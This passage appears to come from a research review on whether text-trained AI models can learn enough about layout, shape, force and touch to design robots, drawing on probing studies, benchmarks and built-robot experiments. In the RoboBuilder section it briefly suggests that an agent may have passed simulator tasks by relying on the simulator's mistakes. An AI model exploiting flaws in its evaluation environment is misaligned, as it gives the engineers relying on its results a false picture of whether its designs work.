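The researchers then looked for a record of the board inside the network. They trained *probes*, small programs that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were usually right. A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information, so the researchers also altered the internal numbers to flip a disc. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that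 the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that simple addition and subtraction can change this record.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples.

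The main objection came in 2024, when a group of researchers argued on LessWrong that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each cover a few squares. One rule might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4 and C4 have probably flipped. Narrow rules are a reason to share Spiegel's doubt about whether any of this carries over to the physical world, because they can work in nearly every ordinary case and then fail in an odd one.

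In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a network trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It almost always gave valid routes, but the map that best fitted its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 67%. A robot designer with the same weakness might place the battery correctly in a thousand ordinary chassis but make it overlap the motor in an L-shaped one. Collision-checking software would catch that mistake, so the designer doesn't need a perfect internal map as long as it runs the check.

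### Maps from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for real geography in the Llama-2 models, which learned from text alone. They gave a model the names of places in the world, the United States and New York City, one at a time, and recorded its internal numbers at the end of each name. They then fitted a probe of the simplest kind:

$$\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$$

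Each row of $A$ holds the model's internal numbers for one place, $\hat{W}$ is a fixed table of weights, and each row of $\hat{Y}$ is a predicted latitude and longitude. The probe only multiplies and adds, so it can't derive much geography by itself. On places left out of the fitting, the probe's predictions for the largest model accounted for about 90% of the variation in location across the world, but well under half within New York.

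Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe using true coordinates, so the model might have stored only which country each place is in, while the probe matched each country to a position. To check, they left whole countries and states out of the fitting. The predictions got worse, but they still tended to put the missing region in roughly the right direction from the others. This is what one would expect if the model had a rough map of its own and the probe converted it to degrees.

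Two later papers extended this work. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found smooth curves and surfaces representing both space and time inside the smallest Llama-2 model, using 17,381 American places and the release dates of 29,503 songs, books and films. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) found that simple probes could recover the positions of 117 parts of the human body from Llama-2's internal representations. The anatomy result is closer to robot design because it concerns how parts fit together inside a larger thing.

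Another way to test a model's knowledge of geography, without probes, is to ask it questions. The 2025 blog post *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, by henry, sampled points of latitude and longitude and asked various models whether each was over land or water. Where a model's next-word probabilities were available, henry compared those for "Land" and "Water" to get a shade of grey for each point. Other models answered four times per point. Willison (2025) picked out the map from Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better ones, but Gemini had learned from images. The Qwen 2.5 models had not learned from images, and their maps went from a blur at the smallest model sizes to recognisable continents at the largest.

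Readers noticed that many models drew New Zealand clearly but had trouble separating Madagascar from Africa. Each point on a map came from a separate question, so no model could see its own map and correct it.

Text contains many lists of towns with their coordinates, and the models may be filling in the gaps between them. That would still count as learning a shape from symbols. But it works for Africa because surveyors measured the coast, and no similar surveys exist for everyday spaces such as kitchens.

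### Rooms described in words

A robot builder also has to reason about layouts that someone has only just described. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) tested models on this with 485 questions about people's written descriptions of real rooms, and with 80 scenes that a program generated from exact coordinates. The models picked out stated facts and reasoned with compass directions well. They did badly when asked what was on someone's left, or at three o'clock from that person's viewpoint. Sometimes they seemed to default to a familiar layout, putting the bed to the north whatever the description said.

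Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on which words tend to occur together and don't build a coherent layout. That goes a little further than the evidence, because a system could have the layout right and still get the change of viewpoint wrong, as people do with stage left and stage right. A designer can calculate a change of viewpoint exactly with the rotation formula, provided the designer sees the need for it.

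A test in words also doesn't show that the ability came from words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a way to separate the two. They averaged a model's internal numbers for text and for images, and took the difference as a direction, $v$. While the model worked on typed puzzles, they removed the part of its internal state $h$ that lay along that direction:

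$$h \leftarrow h - (h^{\top}v)\,v$$

Chameleon-7B, which was trained on text and images together, became 27.6 percentage points less accurate at following navigation instructions but 5.6 points more accurate at evaluating true-or-false expressions. So the model was using something connected with images to solve navigation puzzles that contained no images.

The same removal lowered the score of LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, by only 2 points. But the text-only versions of Qwen already had a direction whose removal lowered scores on spatial puzzles by 18.5 to about 34 points more than on logical ones, and image training strengthened it. Training on text alone can apparently produce this kind of spatial direction in some models but not in others.

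### Drawing and turning shapes

Shape is harder to test than location because a text-only model can't produce a picture directly. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024) got round this by prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write code that draws an object or scene in a given programming language, then running the code to see the result. GPT-3.5 is the better test of what a model can learn from text alone, since GPT-4's training included images.

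The models could draw a wide variety of things, including scenes with several objects, and could often improve a drawing after written feedback. But the drawings were coarse, and the models were surprisingly bad at digits and had particular trouble with sets of shapes in a specific arrangement. This last weakness would be serious in a robot designer, because a chassis with four mounting holes is one such set. The drawings are only moderate evidence of what the models know about shape. They may understate it, because the models had to write each program without seeing what it drew, or overstate it, because the models could imitate the plentiful drawing code online.

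In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of text help a model with vision later. They trained language models from scratch on text alone, in most experiments with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then connected each model to a program that encodes images, trained it briefly on pictures, and tested it on questions about them.

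Text describing how things look helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. Reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the scores until it made up about three-quarters of the training text. The best mixture tested had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. Skills such as reading text in an image or identifying objects depended more on later training with pictures.

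If Han and colleagues are right, a text-only system may learn more about spatial reasoning from geometry and code than from descriptions of scenes such as sunsets, which would fit the encoding view. But average scores in that search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and all the runs used the same random seed. Every model had also been trained on images before the test, so the results show how well text prepares a model for vision.

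Some newer models rotate shapes by calculation. *WM-VLM* (2026) gave multimodal models pictures of blocks to rotate mentally. The stronger ones converted the picture to a list of cube coordinates, then worked out the rotation in text. A half turn about the vertical axis, for example, sends each cube at $(x, y, z)$ to $(-x, -y, z)$. This used a lot of tokens and didn't always work. But the models needed the picture only to get the coordinates, and a designer who already has those in a CAD program can skip that step.

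### Forces and moving parts

Newer tests require models to predict what will happen when things move. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes written questions about everyday physics, such as whether an object floats or sinks. On seven of its nine tasks, models did so poorly when given only the question that the researchers put two solved examples before each one. The models may have learned some physics from the examples, or only what kind of answer was expected.

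*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) sets a harder problem. Each picture shows a contraption of ramps, seesaws, pendulums and dominoes with human figures placed among them, and the model has to say which figures die when someone pushes the first ball. Every scene is paired with a nearly identical one in which a small change reverses the outcome for one figure. In one pair, widening a seesaw's counterweight from 1.25 to 1.5 grid squares keeps a row of spikes from hitting a person lying underneath. Giving the same answer for both scenes scores 50% on that figure.

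Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SpaceAct*, let models act. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the models moved a camera, built with bricks, threaded objects through gaps and assembled mechanisms, with up to 100 turns to get each task right. Three leading multimodal models took both tests:

| Model | DominoBench: right about the deciding person | The same, with the key calculation written out | SpaceAct: tasks solved |
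| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 70% | 83% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 71% | 92% | 66% |

The DominoBench figures are for a set of 124 scenes. Seven other models solved about a quarter of the SpaceAct tasks on average.

Misreading the images explains little of the models' difficulty with DominoBench. When Ferrara replaced the images with exact coordinates in text, three Claude models scored between 60% and 64%, compared with 57% to 59% from images. The models usually failed to identify and calculate the relevant quantity. For the seesaw, they needed to compare the turning effect of the falling ball with the one holding the arm up. Most of the models could solve the problem when given the calculation and its inputs.

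Ferrara turned off the models' tools and picked scenes close to a tipping point. A real designer could put the coordinates into a physics simulator, and should choose a counterweight that isn't so close to failing. Some of the help consisted of speeds and other quantities that a still image can't show. So the test is a good measure of unaided prediction, but a designer with a simulator needs that skill less.

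Claude Opus 5.5 did worst of the three models at prediction but best at SpaceAct, where a model can look again, bump into something and correct itself. The tests differ in many other ways, but the results fit the idea that feedback can make up for poor prediction.

SpaceAct also tested models without pictures. On five tasks, removing the pictures cut the top three models' success rate from 87% to 53% and raised collisions from 3.6 to 33.5 per attempt. Success fell only from 89% to 78% where a blocked move revealed an obstacle's position, because the models located obstacles by hitting them. It fell from 83% to 17% where they needed to know the whole scene at once.

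The models did better when they had exact positions as well as pictures. On eight tasks, the same three models succeeded in 82% of attempts using pictures alone and averaged 5.2 collisions. Adding a written plan raised the success rate to 95% but didn't reduce collisions. When the simulator also gave them exact positions as text, they solved every task and averaged 0.5 collisions. They still had the pictures, so this doesn't prove that text alone would have been enough, but it's what the measurement view would predict.

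*PhysMent* (2026) tests a language model in a situation closer to a robot builder's. Its questions omit quantities, so the model has to decide what to measure, using 26 tools for measuring and disturbing objects in the MuJoCo simulator.

### How things feel

The best-known evidence of a limit comes from word ratings. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Both rated, for example, how pleasant a flower is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through hand actions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

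Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with one another. Across the four models, this was so in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales like pleasantness and size, 4 of 24 on the senses, and only 2 of 20 on movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives some of the correlations, where 1 means that the model ranked the words exactly as people did and 0 means no relation:

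| What people rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasantness | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu and colleagues suggest either that people seldom describe movements in writing or that ideas about movement depend more on having a body. The first explanation fits Tintner's complaint that the word "reach" does not describe the movement.

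Xu and colleagues also link GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to its image training, because it improved most on the scales closest to vision. But the two models differed in other ways too. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further support for their view that models struggle with the senses and movement, but it also suggests that better training on text can account for some of GPT-4's improvement.

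How researchers question models also seems to affect how closely their answers match people's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts in their own words, and found a large and consistent gap between their lists and people's. It cites other studies in which models came closer to people when asked for ratings.

The bigger problem for a robot builder is that none of this measures competence. A model that misjudges how strongly people associate "wheel" with their hands could still calculate the right torque, and a model that gives perfect ratings could be unable to work out how hard to push.

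### People born blind

People who have never seen provide another way to test what spatial knowledge requires. In 1981 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke described a girl of two and a half who had been blind from birth. An adult walked her from her mother to each of a few other landmarks in a room and back. When she then had to go straight from one of those landmarks to another, along a route nobody had shown her, she usually set off in roughly the right direction.

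The girl had to subtract one position from another. Suppose a pillow is 2 metres straight ahead of her mother and a table is 1.5 metres to her mother's right. The table is then 1.5 metres to the right of the pillow and 2 metres back, a straight walk of 2.5 metres. A text-only system can do this calculation as easily as a person can, but only if someone gives it the two starting distances, which the girl learned by walking. The evidence also comes from only one child, who made a fairly small number of trips.

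Later research on blind adults supports this. *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* reports that people blind from an early age can form mental maps of places and recognise routes. According to *Spatial Competence and Brain Plasticity in Congenital Blindness via Sensory Substitution Devices*, people born blind sometimes do better than blindfolded sighted people. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* says that blind people are about as effective as sighted people within a room, but often find a shopping mall or a city more challenging. *Missing images* notes that they may also take longer to learn a layout.

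Blind people's knowledge of appearance is a closer parallel to learning from text, because few people learn the shape of an elephant by touch. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults born blind, and two groups of sighted adults, to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour and to order them by size. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering what they are told, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these to describe.

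Kim and colleagues concluded that the blind participants had inferred much of what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird, for example, can infer that it probably has feathers and wings without being told. A text-only model could learn facts about shape that nobody had written down in the same way.

People born blind have touch, hearing and a body that moves. *Spatial Knowledge via Auditory Information for Blind Individuals* emphasises that learning through touch requires active exploration. Even Helen Keller learned her first words with water running over her hand. These cases show that a person can learn about space without vision, but not that anyone could do it without any senses, and no known person has grown up that way.

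### Layout, shape, force and feel

The case for learning from text is strongest for layout. Models trained without images recovered an Othello board and a rough map of the world, so text can teach some spatial relations. These reconstructions were less reliable in unusual cases and at fine scales, and robot design depends on fine detail. A designer that learned from text should therefore keep a robot's layout in a CAD program rather than rely on memory.

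The evidence about shape from text-only models is older and weaker. GPT-3.5 could draw recognisable objects but arranged their parts poorly. The multimodal models that rotate blocks as coordinates show that much of this spatial reasoning can be done in text, but not that they would have learned to do it from text alone.

The late-2026 scores on force all come from multimodal models. They can usually apply a formula once they have it, but they are much less reliable at noticing that a counterweight is what matters. A text-only designer would probably share this weakness, since exact coordinates in text barely helped the multimodal models.

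Text-trained models resemble people least in what they know about how things feel to the touch. Studies of blind people can't show how much of this can be learned without touch, because blind people can feel. Designing a robot takes fairly little of this knowledge, but writing instructions for attaching a wheel takes more. For example, "push until it feels snug" is useful advice only if the writer knows how hard a person can push before the plastic cracks.

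## Robots designed by programs, and how they performed when built

A robot's body and its control program depend on each other, which makes robots awkward to design automatically. As Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), even a small change to the body can ruin a controller that worked well before. In condensed form, the problem they describe is to find

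$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega}\,\max_{\pi}\,R(\pi,\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is the body, $\pi$ is the controller, and $R$ is a score for how well the two do the task together. A computer can do the searching, but it needs a simulator or a workshop to work out $R$. So when a program designs a machine that works, it matters who supplied the knowledge of physics.

### Two programs without senses

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack published *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms*, which describes a program that evolved robots out of bars, motors and artificial neurons. The program started with 200 empty designs, changed them at random, simulated them and made more copies of the ones that moved farthest. After hundreds of generations, Lipson and Pollack 3D-printed three of the results and fitted motors. All three crawled. One went about as far as the simulator had predicted,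 but the other two fell well short because their limbs slipped on the floor.

The program had no camera and no text to learn from, but Lipson and Pollack had given it a simulator, so $R$ already included gravity, friction and the behaviour of the motors. They had also chosen a kit of parts that a printer could make. Evolution produced the shapes and gaits. This result counts against any version of the insufficiency view on which a program without senses can't produce a working body at all. But the measurement view would predict the slipping limbs, because the program's information about friction could only be as accurate as its simulator.

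Noyron, a program from the Dubai company LEAP 71, designs rocket engines using rules that engineers wrote by hand. The rules include formulas for combustion and heat flow, the properties of metals and the limits of 3D printers. Given a thrust and a fuel, the program works out a complete engine. In June 2024, a copper engine it designed, with a thrust of 5 kilonewtons, burned kerosene and liquid oxygen on a test stand at Airborne Engineering, a British firm. Testing on another company's stand provides some independent confirmation that the engine worked, although most of the published detail comes from LEAP 71.

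Noyron is close to an ideal example for the encoding view, because the whole design came from hand-written symbols and the engine survived firing. But all of Noyron's physics came from people, and rocket engineers learned much of it by testing earlier engines. Noyron therefore shows that symbols can hold this knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether a system could learn it by reading.

### Ten obstacles and a box of bricks

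Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT asked four AI agents to design small robots that could cross an obstacle course, and then built every design that crossed it in simulation (*RoboBuilder*, 2026). The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI.

All four agents are multimodal. They saw pictures of their robots in simulation and, after a failure, videos of the real ones, so the experiment doesn't test a purely symbolic system. However, the agents submitted their designs as text. Each design was a file that listed every part with its position, orientation and connections, together with a list of timed motor commands.

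The ten obstacles were a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each had three levels of difficulty. The agents could use about 3,000 plastic construction-brick parts of 132 types, including wheels, gears, chains and motors. There are roughly $10^{68}$ ways to put together 25 of these parts, and the median successful robot used 114.

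The robots had no sensors, so one that drifted towards the edge of the bridge would drive off it. In this respect the test was harsher than the one for the kitchen robot, which can stop when it detects a wall.

Before each simulation, a program called a validator checked the file and rejected impossible designs, such as those in which two parts overlapped by more than 0.3 millimetres. It also checked the spacing of gears. With these parts, two gears with 8 and 24 teeth need their centres 16 millimetres apart, and the validator allowed them to be at most 0.15 millimetres too close or 0.6 too far. It could distinguish gears that would turn smoothly from gears that would jam by subtracting the required distance from the distance in the design, whereas words like "round" and "touching" couldn't make that distinction.

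To pass, a robot had to reach the goal in the simulator and stay there, upright and in one piece, for five seconds. It had to do this from the normal start, from a start 1 millimetre to the side, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds. An agent had 30 simulations to achieve this. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part, which it designed by writing a CAD program.

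### Fifteen passes and no crossings

Nehme and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as a probability:

$$\Delta = \Pr(Y = 0 \mid V = 1)$$

$V = 1$ means a design passes in the simulator, and $Y = 1$ means the built robot crosses the real obstacle. So $\Delta$ is the share of simulated successes that fail in reality.

The first version of the simulator used MuJoCo, with public data about the parts and estimates where there was none. Fifteen early designs passed in the simulator. The team built all 15, but in 44 tries on the real courses, none got across. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted away from each other, and loads shifted on slopes.

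Claude Opus 5.5 then had to correct the simulator. It asked for simple bench tests, which people carried out. One tested a pin that joins two beams and resists turning by friction. In the simulator, the pin could resist a torque of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the real pin turned at about 4.5. If the pin held a light arm that stuck out 10 centimetres to the side, the simulated arm could carry 25 grams at its tip, while the real one would droop under a 5-gram weight.

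The team also ran the tilting-board test that would measure the kitchen robot's tyre friction. A plain brick slid at 23 degrees, which gives a friction coefficient of 0.42. A small test car slid at 23 degrees facing one way and at 15 degrees facing the other, so a single coefficient wasn't enough to describe even one car on one board.

The first simulator also left out some kinds of failure, which better numbers couldn't fix. The agent compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs, then added joints that peel apart, gears that slip, chains that skip teeth and batteries whose voltage drops under load. The corrected simulator gave the right outcome for 35 of 38 filmed runs. These included 9 of the 10 runs that the agent hadn't used for fitting, although the results on those 10 influenced which changes were kept.

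A text-only agent couldn't have watched the videos, but written observations might have been enough. Nehme and colleagues list the observation behind each change, and most fit in a few words, such as "the battery box comes off on a steep ramp" and "the motor whines and the wheels never turn". The released videos have no sound, so somebody in the room presumably reported the whine. But an agent that has the video can look for things that no observer thought to mention.

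### Knowledge, search and simulation

With the corrected simulator, the agents did the main set of tasks. There were 40 at each level, one for each agent and obstacle.

| Level | Tasks passed in simulation | Of those, crossed the real course | Real crossings as a share of all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39 of 40 (98%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 75% |
| 2 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 48% |
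| 3 | 19 of 40 (48%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 20% |

Of the 86 robots that passed in simulation, 57 (66%) also crossed in reality. That rate is slightly generous, because each robot got up to three tries and needed only one success. None of the first 15 robots crossed. Their designs were different, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. The agents never saw the 86 robots run in reality before submitting them.

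The gap between simulated and real performance was widest on the hardest courses. Robots stalled at a step or a wall, fell off, tipped over or got stuck hanging under the rope. The causes included flexing frames, gear trains assembled too tightly, and small differences between builds. A simulation of the ideal robot would not include those differences, however accurate its measurements. Measuring the parts therefore narrows the gap, but a design also needs some margin for variation in how people assemble it.

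Nehme and colleagues gave the same tasks to two search programs without engineering knowledge. One assembled robots at random, and the other used a genetic algorithm derived from Lipson and Pollack's method. Limited to 30 simulations per task, as the agents were, neither program passed any task. With 300 simulations per task, they passed 3 of 20 attempts at level 1. The search programs designed cars and tracked vehicles, while the agents also designed legs, booms, rope trolleys and spoked wheels that climb.

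Search can also design robots, but the evolved robots of 2000 came out of tens of thousands of simulated machines, far more than 30. The result suggests that the agents started with a lot of useful knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 passed with its first concept in 57% of its runs. Agents of all kinds changed concept in only 4% of the steps from one simulation to the next, and the ones that explored more ideas didn't pass more often. Nehme and colleagues think built-in engineering knowledge was the agents' main advantage.

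If so, the encoding view gains some support, because people tend to write engineering knowledge down. The agents had no internet access during the tasks, so they relied on their training and the reference documents that came with each task. But that training included images, and they could have learned what a rope trolley looks like from a photograph.

The models' knowledge alone wasn't enough to design working robots reliably either. Nehme and colleagues also had each model produce a design in a single call, with no simulator. The best model passed 2 of 30 tasks, and the four together passed 5 of 120. The models also got no reports from the validator, so some designs may have failed because they were illegal rather than because the model got the physics wrong. The validator and the simulator are both programs that work out consequences from numbers, so a purely symbolic system could run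 them too, but it would have to read the results as numbers.

The agents did much worse when a single robot had to cross all ten obstacles. Each agent could pass at least nine level-1 obstacles with separate robots, but the best all-purpose robot passed only six. The obstacles have conflicting requirements, since the bridge requires a narrow robot, the bumps a high one, and the rope a light one that hangs from above. When specialist agents split the work and another agent combined their designs, the best result rose to seven in simulation. Each arrangement ran only once, so a difference of one obstacle could be chance.

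### A second attempt after a failure

At levels 1 and 2, eighteen robots passed in simulation and then failed on the real course. Nehme and colleagues sent each failure back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent watched the videos, wrote down where the real run differed from the simulated one, and could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator. The change counted only if the old design then failed in the simulator too. The agent then designed a new robot, which had to pass at least three of five simulations that slightly varied motor strength and other uncertain values.

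Claude Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels that climbed over the bumps in simulation but spun against a real one without climbing it. It lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bump from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated wheels began to spin in the same way. It then replaced the wheels with slower, stronger wheel-legs driven by a worm gear, and the new robot got across.

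After one round of this, only 5 of the 18 failures remained. The share of simulated passes that held in reality rose from 73% to 93%.

| Agent | Tasks passed in simulation (of 30) | Built robots that crossed | Crossed at levels 1 and 2 | The same, after redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 15 of 24 | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 of 23 | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 14 of 23 | 71% | 88% |
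| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 11 of 16 | 77% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks in the simulator, which it had corrected, but its robots were the least likely to work at the first two levels. The numbers are small, so this difference may be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that an agent that is very good at passing tasks in a simulator sometimes relies on the simulator's mistakes.

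The experiment can't show how much the videos contributed to the rise to 93%, because no group of agents redesigned without watching them. If one case that Nehme and colleagues left out of the percentages is counted, 14 of 18 redesigned robots crossed, or 78%, compared with 73% of first designs at the same levels. Perhaps a fresh attempt without video would have done nearly as well. That is probably too pessimistic about the videos, because the failures would tend to come from the harder combinations of agent and obstacle, where a second attempt without video would also be likely to fail.

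The insufficiency view would be much stronger if agents needed to see what went wrong. RoboBuilder gave every agent pictures at every stage and told agents to diagnose failures from both the numbers and the two camera views, so its results don't show how much the pictures contributed. A later section describes how a text-only rerun could.

### What pictures may have added

*RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 51 robot engineering tasks in simulation, from operating a robot arm in a kitchen to training a humanoid to dance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did much better than the rest. Their lead was greatest on tasks that involved interpreting camera images and responding to what happened. Ma and colleagues suggest that much of the lead comes from these two models' better understanding of what they see.

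That advantage didn't carry over much to mechanical design. GPT-6 Astra scored 71 out of 100 at estimating a block's position from images, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13. On the two mechanical design tasks, they averaged 58 and 51. Seeing well may matter less for designing a machine than for operating one, which would fit the encoding view. But both design scores are mediocre, so something other than poor vision may also have limited the models.

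Ma and colleagues conclude that the physical consequences of a design remain hard for every model. In one task, a model had to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms while the arm reached for 12 points on a shelf. Most of the bases were structurally valid, but every model scored zero for the bases' margin against tipping over when standing still.

The calculation is simple. If an arm holds a 2-kilogram load 60 centimetres beyond the wheels, the load's turning effect is about 12 newton-metres, and the arm's own weight adds to it. The base's weight, acting on the other side of the wheels, must have a larger turning effect than the load and arm combined. As with the seesaw in DominoBench, the hard part may be noticing which calculation matters. But the zeros are partly due to strict marking. Each base got credit only for the worst of its three arms, and the instructions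 named the required properties without saying exactly how the test would measure them.

The other task involved GELLO arms, small copies of a robot arm that a person moves by hand to steer the real one. The model had to add springs and counterweights so that the copy would stay where the person left it, and write software to correct any remaining imbalance. The test used copies whose parts had slightly different masses, which the model didn't know in advance. Its software could choose 15 poses in which to take measurements, then adjust to the results. Some of the knowledge the task requires can therefore come only from measurement. A text-only system could do this part on equal terms, because poses and torques are numbers. Scores ranged from 16 to 56.

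*RobotDesignGPT* (Sontakke, Kumar and Ha, 2026) compared designs made with and without visual feedback. The system used GPT-4o, a multimodal model, to turn a request such as "rhinoceros" into a jointed robot. It first worked from text, then compared a picture of the result with a photograph of the animal and made corrections. From text, it gave all 20 creatures a sensible skeleton but sometimes got the relative sizes of the parts wrong. Forty-four people rated ten of the robots and found the corrected versions significantly more lifelike.

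Pictures clearly helped there, but the people were judging resemblance, and a robot doesn't need to look like a rhinoceros to climb a ramp. The finding about sizes is more relevant, because a leg of the wrong length is also a mechanical problem. But a designer working from a specification could check the length by reading it in the file.

### Catalogues and templates

Language models can fail even at design problems that hardly involve pictures, such as choosing a motor, a battery and wheels by comparing numbers in a catalogue. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, gave GPT-5.5 the catalogues and requirements for a small quadcopter and for a robot that follows a line on the floor. They asked it to pick the parts directly, 15 times for each robot. They could confirm none of the 30 designs as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one requirement,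 and the catalogues lacked the data to check the other seven fully.

Their alternative was to have GPT-5.5 write down the engineering instead of choosing the parts. It produced formulas such as this one, which says that the motor and wheels must be able to reach the required speed:

$$v_{\text{target}} \le \pi\, d_{\text{wheel}}\, n_{\text{motor}}$$

Here $d_{\text{wheel}}$ is the wheel's diameter and $n_{\text{motor}}$ is the motor's speed in turns per second. With wheels 6 centimetres across and a motor that makes two turns a second, the kitchen robot could reach at most 38 centimetres a second. A person checked the formulas, asked for corrections and added facts about the particular robot. The final version for the line follower had 61 such constraints. Ordinary optimisation software then searched the catalogues for the best combinations, and could guarantee that they met every constraint.

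Wilhelm and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only what is in the formulas. They had an expert write a separate set of formulas for the line follower. Only 29 of the 69 best designs from the expert's formulas were definitely feasible under the other set, and only 7 of the 34 best designs from the other set were feasible under the expert's. The two sets differed most on how long the battery would last, because the expert counted all the energy on the label, while the other formulas counted only part of it as usable.

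This makes the 0 out of 30 look less damning, because most of a human expert's designs also failed to pass cleanly under the same formulas. Designs that are optimal under one set of assumptions tend to sit at the limit of what those assumptions allow, so they are especially likely to fail under another set. The result also shows how little can be settled without testing. Two competent descriptions of the same robot disagreed about which designs would work, and running down a battery could show which was right about the battery. Wilhelm and colleagues similarly say that friction and losses in the gears may require experiments, however well the model reasons.

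People can also put their knowledge into a template. In *Lang2Morph*, Qiao, Gilday and colleagues (2025) used a language model to design robotic hands from requests such as "securely lifting heavy loads". The hands were all variations on an existing printable design with adjustable fingers. When the model, GPT-5.4-mini, chose the settings directly, 27 of 90 hands satisfied the geometric rules, compared with 26 when the settings were random. When the model worked through the task in stages, with programs checking each stage, the number rose to 88.

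The model was no better than chance at staying within the rules unaided. Some of those rules are conventions of the template, such as a maximum finger length of 200 millimetres, and breaking them doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstands hands. The hands' performance is a better test. Qiao and colleagues printed three hands and tried each on the same tasks. The hand meant for delicate work was best at picking up a card, and the one meant for tools was best at turning a screwdriver. The hand meant for heavy loads held an extra 3 kilograms in every trial, while the delicate hand failed every time at 2 kilograms or more.

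A few words about a task had therefore led to physically important differences in shape. The template made this much easier, since its makers had already worked out how a printed finger should bend. The system also used pictures of the hands to rank the candidates. Even so, one would expect text to contain the kind of knowledge that matches thick fingers to heavy loads and slender ones to cards.

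### Feedback in words

In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to that of a purely symbolic system. They had language models design *continuum robots*, which bend along their whole length like a tentacle when motors pull on cords inside them. A model wrote each robot as a text file for the physics simulator MuJoCo. A program then ran the file, moved each motor and checked for problems, such as a motor that had no effect or a body that collided with itself. The program reported the problems to the model as structured feedback, and the loop they describe didn't require the model to look at anything.

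When GPT-5 wrote a whole design in one go, almost none of the designs ran properly. With up to eight rounds of feedback and correction, about 96% did. A standard learning program then trained each robot to do its task, and on average 26.7% of the designs succeeded across 14 very different tasks. The success rate was 79% for pressing a button and 47% for crossing flat ground, but only 7% for opening drawers and zero for brushing a wall with steady force.

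People supplied some of the physics here too. They wrote the rules for diagnosing faults, gave the model examples of how such robots are put together, and decided what training would reward for each task. For the grippers, they also read the model's explanation of its design and grouped the motors so that matching fingers would move together.

Chen and colleagues built three of their most successful designs, all for catching or grasping objects, and all three did their tasks in reality. They chose the three for their performance in simulation, so the result isn't a success rate comparable to RoboBuilder's. Other designs that worked in simulation were impossible to build. In some, a cord passed through a part of the body. In others, a motor delivered far more power than any real motor of that size could. A validator could detect the cord errors from geometry alone, but to detect the motor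 errors it would need a table of real motors' measured capabilities, which any supplier publishes.

GPT-5 had learned from images, even if it didn't need them for this. But Chen and colleagues also tried other models on the task of crossing flat ground, and three of them, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, are text-only.

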